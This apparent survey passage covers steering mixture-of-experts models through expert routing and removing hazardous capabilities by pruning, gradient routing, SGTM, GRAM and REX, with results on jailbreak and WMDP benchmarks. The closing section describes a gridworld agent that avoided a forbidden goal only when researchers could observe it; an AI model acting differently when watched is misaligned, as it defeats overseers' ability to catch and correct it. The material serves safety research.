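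In the safety tests, most models had little room to improve, since 18 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark started with at least 97% safe replies. The headline gain of 20 points was for Qwen3 on StrongREJECT prompts combined with a jailbreak, a text designed to get around safety training. Steering raised the share of safe replies from 7% to 27%, so most replies were still unsafe. Mixtral improved from 12% to 17% on the same test, from 74% to 77% on TDC2023, from 66% to 80% on MaliciousInstruct and from 82% to 86% on AdvBench.

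These gains did not make the models refuse harmless requests, and their text stayed fluent. Fayyaz and colleagues warn that the same switches can also make a model less safe.

### Shorter reasoning with the same accuracy

Two of the SteerMoE researchers later used the same switches to shorten models' reasoning. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) observed that reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after they have found it. They split the models' written reasoning into short segments and had GPT-5.5 label each one as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion.

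The router's scores contain much of this information. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a simple classifier using the scores from nine layers identified the behaviour about as well as one using the whole residual stream at the best layer. The experts associated with a behaviour were also fairly stable across subjects. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the ten most strongly associated experts in one layer were the same on all six datasets, which ranged from mathematics to common sense.

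Wang, Fayyaz and Peng then forced or blocked such experts in four models on four benchmarks. They chose the experts using separate development questions and fixed the choice before testing. Steering reduced the number of generated tokens in all 16 cases, by a median of 30.4%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in 14 cases and fell by at most 0.5 points in the other two. The steered models also did better than unsteered models that were instructed to be concise.

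Applying the same change to equal numbers of random experts made the text longer in 14 of the 16 cases. The choice of experts therefore matters, but it is unclear how much the labels contribute, because the selected experts were the best of several candidates on the development questions, while the random sets were not chosen this way. The successful changes also included blocking experts associated with planning, although the labels would suggest blocking a different behaviour to prevent excessive checking. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng themselves say that an association with a behaviour doesn't establish what an expert controls.

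### Forcing a token onto another token's path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested a more specific prediction. If the experts that process a token reflect its meaning, then sending another token through the same experts should move the output toward that meaning. For each layer, they found the expert that most often ranked first on a set of example tokens. They then added a fixed number, usually 8, to its score before the router made its choice:

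new score = old score + 8

This is a much stronger push than SteerMoE's. In the example with four experts, it would give expert 4 more than 99% of the weight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it raised the chosen expert's weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that ranks first without steering.

The first test used the colon, which introduces a type in Python code and separates hours from minutes in a time. When Athmaram and colleagues sent colons in code through the experts for times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters that followed. With a random path, it was 2%. The model wrote strings such as "188108824081", so the path made it write numbers but not plausible times.

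Paths for subjects had a weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a path for religion from Chinese words and applied it to neutral English openings such as "Let me tell you about". English religious words became about seven times as likely as with a random path. The two languages share no tokens here, so the path must represent more than the example words. But the probability of English religious words rose only from about 0.1% to 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed.

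Digits may have a larger effect on the text because once the model has written one digit, another becomes more likely. Forcing the path on for only the first four generated tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. A single religious word may not have the same effect on the words that follow.

Most subjects could not be steered reliably. Steering worked well for religion and money and weakly for law, but had no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. The path for nature made words about nature less likely and words about religion more likely. Results also varied between models, and the religion path had no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

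### Comparison with steering along a direction

The main alternative is to add a vector d to the residual stream h, which works in dense models as well. Researchers usually calculate the vector by difference-in-means:

h′ = h + αd, where d = average(h with the behaviour) − average(h without it)

The number α sets the strength. A direction can represent a behaviour that no single expert handles and change it by any amount, whereas an expert switch is limited to the experts the model has. But in a mixture-of-experts model, changing h also changes the router's scores, so the router may send the steered token to different experts. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four direction methods on Mixtral and found an average success rate of 9.5%. The rate rose to 51.8% when the model had to keep its original experts.

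Their own method, RARE, removes the part of the direction that the router can detect. Let R be the router's matrix, and let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span everything R reads. The method replaces d with

d′ = d − QQᵀd

so that Rd′ = 0 and the router's scores in that layer stay the same. If a router read only the first coordinate, for example, RARE would set the first coordinate of d to zero. It also corrects for changes in the router's scores in some later layers.

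Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues compared RARE with RepE, a standard direction method, and, in one test, with SteerMoE. The table gives percentages averaged over six models.

| Measure | Unsteered | RepE | SteerMoE | RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the true answer (TruthfulQA) | 41.0 | 42.2 | – | 58.6 |
| Prefers a newly inserted fact | 16.8 | 28.8 | – | 96.3 |
| Keeps a neighbouring fact | 85.0 | 68.8 | – | 22.9 |
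| General knowledge (MMLU) after steering refusals | 77.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 67.8 |

The last row is the only direct comparison between switching experts and steering along a direction. SteerMoE changed the models' refusal behaviour more than RepE did and somewhat less than RARE on average, but all three methods lowered general-knowledge scores by at least ten points. SteerMoE's own control tests suggest a smaller drop, although those tests measured simpler abilities and used other kinds of steering. RARE succeeded with new facts but usually changed neighbouring facts as well.

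Keeping the routing fixed explains only part of RARE's advantage. RARE scored 46.5% on TruthfulQA when the direction was a simple difference of averages, and most of the further gain came from calculating the direction in a more elaborate way.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues argue that routing mainly follows the content of a request, not the model's response to it. In three models, a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request used more similar sets of experts than refusals of two different requests did. This doesn't rule out SteerMoE, which needs only a consistent difference in some experts, but it suggests that much of a behaviour depends on what happens inside the experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, similarly found that how often an expert runs does not reliably predict whether its output provides a useful steering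 direction for refusals.

### Units that predict a behaviour without controlling it

The clearest negative result for expert switching concerns stereotypes. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, looked for experts whose use changes when a sentence mentions a person's gender, race, religion or nationality. They gave each expert a sensitivity φ between 0 and 1 and reduced its probability accordingly:

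p′ ∝ p · max(1 − λφ, 0)

where λ sets the strength, and the new probabilities again add up to one. They measured how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a closely matched alternative. A model with no preference would score 50%. OLMoE started at 68.4% and ended at 67.8%. In the four models where they found a usable setting, the score changed by at most 1.3 points, and random changes to the routing had effects of similar size.

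These experts may only respond to mentions of a group, while the stereotype comes from elsewhere. The intervention was also smaller than it looks. In OLMoE, it moved only about 5% of the routing probability away from the experts originally selected, although it changed the set of selected experts on 99.7% of tokens in the one layer where it was applied. Most of that layer's computation may have stayed much the same, and the researchers did not intervene in the other layers.

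Switching off a unit can also fail to change the output because other units compensate. Suppose a model gives an answer whenever its score reaches 2, and two units each add 2. Removing either unit leaves the answer unchanged, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both changes the answer. In mixture-of-experts models, the router also replaces a blocked expert with another. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that training models to spread work evenly across experts helps them fall back on similar ones. This fits their finding that they could block many more experts than they could force on before Qwen3's text lost fluency, although they did not directly measure what the replacements do.

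An effect can also depend on many layers at once. When Athmaram and colleagues forced only the few experts shared by a subject's Chinese and English words, the subject's words became two to four times as likely. Forcing the whole path through the middle layers made them 17 to 28 times as likely. A weak effect in a single layer therefore doesn't show that the units there are unimportant.

Even in models designed to have separable experts, an expert with a recognisable role can't always be used to control the output. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* describes steering a GPT-2 model toward subjects such as climate change by adding a vector associated with one expert to the layer's input. The paper demonstrates this with four hand-picked experts and reports that many others did not steer the text in an understandable way.

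### Where a fact is found and where to edit it

Similarly, locating a fact in a model does not necessarily show where best to edit it. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the input so that the model no longer recalls a fact, then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings the fact back.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, showed that the layer identified by tracing can be the wrong place to edit a fact, and that editing a different layer often works. Hase and colleagues also point out that a successful edit in the traced layer doesn't show that this layer is necessary for the change or the best place to make it. Edits in other layers may work because layers pass information on through the residual stream. If layer 6 adds a fact that layer 20 uses, an edit in layer 12 could overwrite the fact even if layer 12 had no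 role in recalling it.

A later paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), reports that carefully optimised edits in randomly chosen places can work as well as training the whole model to show the behaviour. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the behaviour in the edited place, unless similar edits elsewhere fail.

### Abilities that depend on attention

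Some abilities depend on parts of the model outside the feed-forward layers, such as the attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set the outputs of selected heads to zero in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and measured the effect on mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing. Zeroing only five heads lowered performance on the target ability by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact.

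Testing every head separately would take thousands of runs. Bair and colleagues instead removed random sets of heads and fitted the results with a simple model:

accuracy ≈ b + Σ xⱼ, summed over the removed heads

Here b is the accuracy with no heads removed, and xⱼ is the estimated effect of removing head j. The fit favours solutions in which most xⱼ are zero, so it needs up to 50 times fewer runs than testing the heads one at a time. But it assumes that the effects of removing different heads add up, which is false when one head can compensate for the loss of another.

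The five heads are necessary for full performance but not sufficient. When the researchers kept only the heads for a task and removed most of the others, performance was poor. They also found heads that many abilities depend on. For feed-forward units, this means switching off every expert associated with mathematics could still leave important parts of the ability in place. And if switching off a unit damages an ability, that doesn't show the unit contains all of it.

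### Measuring whether a switch works

A convincing test measures the target behaviour in the text the model writes, since a change in probabilities may not change the text. It also measures side effects on general ability and on closely related behaviour. For example, a switch meant to stop a model from writing Python should be tested on other programming languages and on history questions, as in Monet's knockouts.

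Fluency needs a separate score because a model that produces nonsense gives no harmful advice and makes no false claims about a document, so damage could look like success on some measures of safety or faithfulness. Comparing several strengths shows whether the target behaviour changes before the text starts to break down.

Researchers should then repeat the test with an equal number of random units. Matching the number may not be enough, because random units may run less often or write less to the residual stream than the selected ones. Athmaram and colleagues therefore also compared the religion experts with experts that ran equally often and with experts whose outputs were equally large. Religious words were 3.7 times as likely with the religion experts as with the first control and 6.6 times as likely as with the second, so neither frequency nor output size explains the effect. If researchers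 searched for the best set of selected units, they should search equally hard among random ones.

Finally, the test prompts should be new. Lee and colleagues chose their layers and strengths partly using sentences that also appeared in the evaluation, which would normally make a method look better than it is. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng kept the selection and evaluation sets separate. The test prompts should also differ in wording and subject from those used to find the units, because if a switch works only on familiar phrasing, its units may respond to the phrasing rather than the behaviour.

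## Confining a capability to units that can be deleted

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo a switch made while the model runs, as with Monet's masks. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. If such a model contains knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, its developer would like to delete the units that hold this knowledge before release and keep the rest.

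The forget set is text that represents the unwanted capability, and the retain set is text that represents the capabilities to keep. A good deletion makes the model much worse on the forget set, hardly changes its performance on the retain set, and lasts through further training. Researchers usually judge deletion against data filtering, which means training a new model from scratch without the forget set. Filtering is meant to keep the model from ever learning the material, but every combination of capabilities needs its own training run, and the model still learns from any unwanted documents that the filter misses.

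### Pruning after ordinary training

The simplest approach starts with an ordinary trained model and deletes the neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron n by

score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

where I is the neuron's average absolute activation on the text in question and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1. They delete the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recompute the scores and repeat. Recomputing them works slightly better than deleting everything at once, perhaps because other neurons can take over from the deleted ones.

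Pochinkov and Schoots removed programming ability from models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In the largest OPT model, from Meta, cutting next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by 20%. When they limited the loss on general text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder still, as one would expect of such similar abilities. The score also measures only activity, a weakness it shares with average precision.

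They did not test how quickly the pruned models could relearn to program. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lo and colleagues in which models relearned a concept very quickly after pruning had removed it.

In a mixture-of-experts model, unlearning can target experts instead of neurons. SEUF (Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) finds the experts most involved with the forget set and trains only those experts to unlearn it. It also keeps the router selecting them, since the same text could otherwise go to other experts that still have the knowledge. But Jin, Ma and colleagues point out in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) that SEUF only overwrites weights inside experts that the released model keeps. And if an expert handles both compiler instructions and spices, overwriting it to remove one may damage the other.

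### Gradient routing

Pruning and SEUF both require finding a capability that training has already spread through the model. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which lets developers choose in advance where the capability will go.

Ordinary training computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the loss. Gradient routing blocks some of these gradients, depending on the text. Let a be a layer's activations, and let m be a mask of ones and zeros that the researcher chooses for that text. The model then continues with

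a′ = m * a + (1 − m) * stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. Since a′ equals a, the model's predictions don't change. But of the weights that produce a, only those behind a coordinate with a mask of 1 learn from the text.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, route the forget set to them during training, and then delete them. A few steps of training on retain text then repair some of the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using every story that mentions trees, forests or woodlands as the forget set. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more than data filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forget stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering held up best against retraining. After correcting for gradient routing's worse general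 performance, Cloud and colleagues found that it did about as well as RMU, a standard unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on forget text. Gradient routing harmed general performance more as they routed more text.

They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially did more harm to the text they wanted to keep. The intended effect appeared only after the model was trained for 32 steps on web text and up to 20 steps on two biology documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the result,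 so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. However, training on two documents is a very mild test of whether the model can relearn virology.

Gradient routing can work with incomplete labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. For example, if training on labelled text has already produced a virus detector in the chosen neurons, that detector helps predict unlabelled text about viruses, which leaves less error for other neurons to learn from. This requires the chosen neurons to run on unlabelled text too. The effect was absent in DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own expert and runs only that expert.

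### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every block for the forget set and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Text | What runs | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | Everything | Only the reserved weights |
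| Unlabelled or uncertain | Everything | All weights |
| Labelled as retain | Everything except the reserved weights | Only the other weights |

The last group teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero after training.

SGTM also computes all the gradients as usual and then discards those of the weights that shouldn't change. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked the gradients of activations, which disturbs the signal passed back to earlier layers and still lets forget text update the matrix after the neurons.

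To measure how well this copes with missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each block, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They then calculated

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens seen

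With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. The model's leakage also fell as its size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish is an easy case, though, because it has so many words that English lacks. Shilov and colleagues also didn't apply the correction they use elsewhere for artificially high losses after deletion, so the true leakage could be higher.

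Their more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which drops only biology articles, and a strict one, which also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a high number means poor performance.

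| Text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more knowledge of biology than either filter and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The filtered models did better on general topics than an ordinary model because the computation saved by filtering was used to train them on more text about those topics.

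Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. The RMU model needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, about two-thirds of the biology in the dataset. Some of SGTM's removal was shallower than these totals suggest, since its model at first regained biology faster than a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general topics, before the two converged.

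Even before deletion, the SGTM model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, because only a small part of it could learn from biology articles. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and fewer blocked gradients, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and still reached a penalty of 88% after it. This matters to a developer who wants to offer the full model to some users and the reduced one to everyone else.

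### Modules for different users

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed their method, GRAM, for this purpose. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and one small module for each sensitive domain:

output = core(x) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ is module i, and mᵢ is 1 if the user is allowed to have that module's capability and 0 otherwise. The developer sets m, so training does not determine when to use a module. A single training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations.

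In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each domain supplied 0.25% of the training text. A domain's module always learned from that domain's text, and the core learned from it half the time. On other text, a random module ran alongside the core a fifth of the time, so that the core would work with or without the modules.

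GRAM nearly matched models trained separately on filtered data, both on the domains it kept and on those it removed. Training the filtered models took five times as much computation. Roland and colleagues then tried to restore each removed domain by retraining on about half a million tokens from it, or 1.3% of that domain's training text, for up to 200 passes. GRAM withstood this about as well as the filtered models did, but the retraining mostly undid MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after the original training.

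Roland and colleagues score each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A 26-million-parameter GRAM model, trained on children's stories with four topics as modules, scored 0.77 on the removed topics, 0.95 on those it kept and 0.94 on everything else. Retraining on a small sample raised the score on the removed topics to 0.86, compared with a rise from 0.78 to 0.87 for the filtered models. The score on removed topics stays fairly high because stories about aliens, for example, use mostly the same language as other stories. Given a story in which a boy hears a whirring noise outside, the model with its alien module wrote that he found a small alien in the yard. Without the module, it wrote fluently about robots working in the fields. In tests on the real domains, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, scores on removed domains fell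 as model size increased, for both GRAM and filtering.

Roland and colleagues got similar results by training a core model first and then a separate LoRA adapter for each domain. GRAM did better when several domains were active at once. It also did much better when half of the text had no labels, scoring 0.60 on the removed domains, where lower is better, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. It did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

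### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM all require training from scratch. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues described REX, which adds removable experts to an already trained mixture-of-experts model and moves hazardous knowledge into them. They tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Intern-S2, which are far larger than the models in the earlier experiments.

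REX finds the eight experts in each layer that run more often on hazardous text than on general text, using the same difference in frequencies as SteerMoE. It copies them to make the new experts and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while general text updates only the original experts and the router, with the new experts blocked.

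Extra loss terms teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. For general text, one of them is

max(0, δ − (s − h))

where s is the lowest score that gets an original expert selected, h is the highest score of any new expert, and δ is a safety margin. If s is 2.0, h is 1.8 and δ is 0.5, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes the new expert's score further down. Finally, Jin and colleagues delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the rest of the model.

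The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The last three rows show accuracy after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU on the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
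| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| *After further training:* | | | |
| RMU on the original model | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and RMU, then training | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU, then training with the new experts in place, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deletion alone removed only 16% to 35% of the models' margin over guessing. Adding the new experts back to the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they hold the knowledge. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect. But much of the knowledge evidently also remained in the original weights, where RMU had to suppress it.

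In Qwen and Intern-S2, further training of the reduced model returned the score almost exactly to its level after deletion alone. This suggests that the training undid RMU but couldn't replace what the deleted experts had contributed. In Gemma, part of RMU's effect survived.

The best results, in the last row, come from a procedure that only the developer can follow. The new experts stay in the model during the further training and store much of what it relearns about biology, so the developer removes that knowledge by deleting them. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the row above better indicates what would happen if they trained it further. Jin and colleagues had also removed the life-science parts of the instruction data, so the rebound happened without anyone trying to teach the models biology. Deliberate retraining could well bring back more.

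The side effects were mostly in related subjects. Before the further training, scores on the general MMLU exam dropped by 4.0 to 5.6 points, and more than half of each drop came from biology and health, which make up 15% of the questions. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points, but Gemma's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Further training recovered most of that loss.

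### Assigned and discovered functions

A correct description of a discovered unit doesn't establish whether other units do the same thing. Roland and colleagues instead assigned their virology module its function by choosing the text that trained it, and they limited how much the core could learn from that text. Removing the capability by deleting the module depends on this limit, which studying the module alone could not establish.

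But we can know what a unit learned from without knowing what it computes. A module trained on virology papers might also learn how scientific papers are laid out. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by training the core on general papers in the same format. They also found that deleting a module raised the loss mainly on a few specialised words, and that turning its strength up from zero to one gradually restored the capability without affecting performance on general text. These tests check whether the capability is confined to the module, but the module is still an ordinary feed-forward layer with hundreds of neurons that nobody has described.

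Assignment also produces only the units that someone specified in advance. Four modules can separate virology from Lisp, but they don't reveal how the core answers a question about history.

### Leaks, rebuilt knowledge and missing labels

Some leakage into the rest of the model is deliberate, because strict separation lowers performance on the topics the model keeps. In the 26-million-parameter GRAM model, when the core never learned from the four topics, the score was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on those it kept. When the core always learned from them, the scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04. A developer has to choose a setting between these two, and nobody has established how much leakage is safe for a capability such as designing a pathogen. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they measured prediction loss.

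A model could also rebuild deleted knowledge from what remains. General biology covers much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon, and a capable model might work out the rest. Removing all of that biology too would make the model useless to doctors. Users can also put the missing information in the prompt. Data filtering doesn't prevent this, and Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM won't either. The problem may grow with the model's ability to reason, and experiments on small models can't show whether it does. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

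Finally, each of these methods needs examples of what to remove. Biology papers are easy to collect, but no comparable collection exists of a model's own deceptive behaviour, and one would be hard to build if the model behaves well when watched. In a toy version of this problem, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid with two goals, a diamond that it should reach and a ghost that it should avoid. The researchers could see which goal it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which goals they could see. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when the researchers could see it, and to go to it when it was nearby and they could not.

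Using gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues trained one expert for each goal on the observed episodes, then used only the diamond expert. With 5% of goals observable, this agent did about as well as the other methods with six times as much observation. This result is encouraging for behaviours that people can sometimes catch, but the method still needed some labelled examples, and the test took place in a simple world where the agent could act sensibly with one expert switched off.
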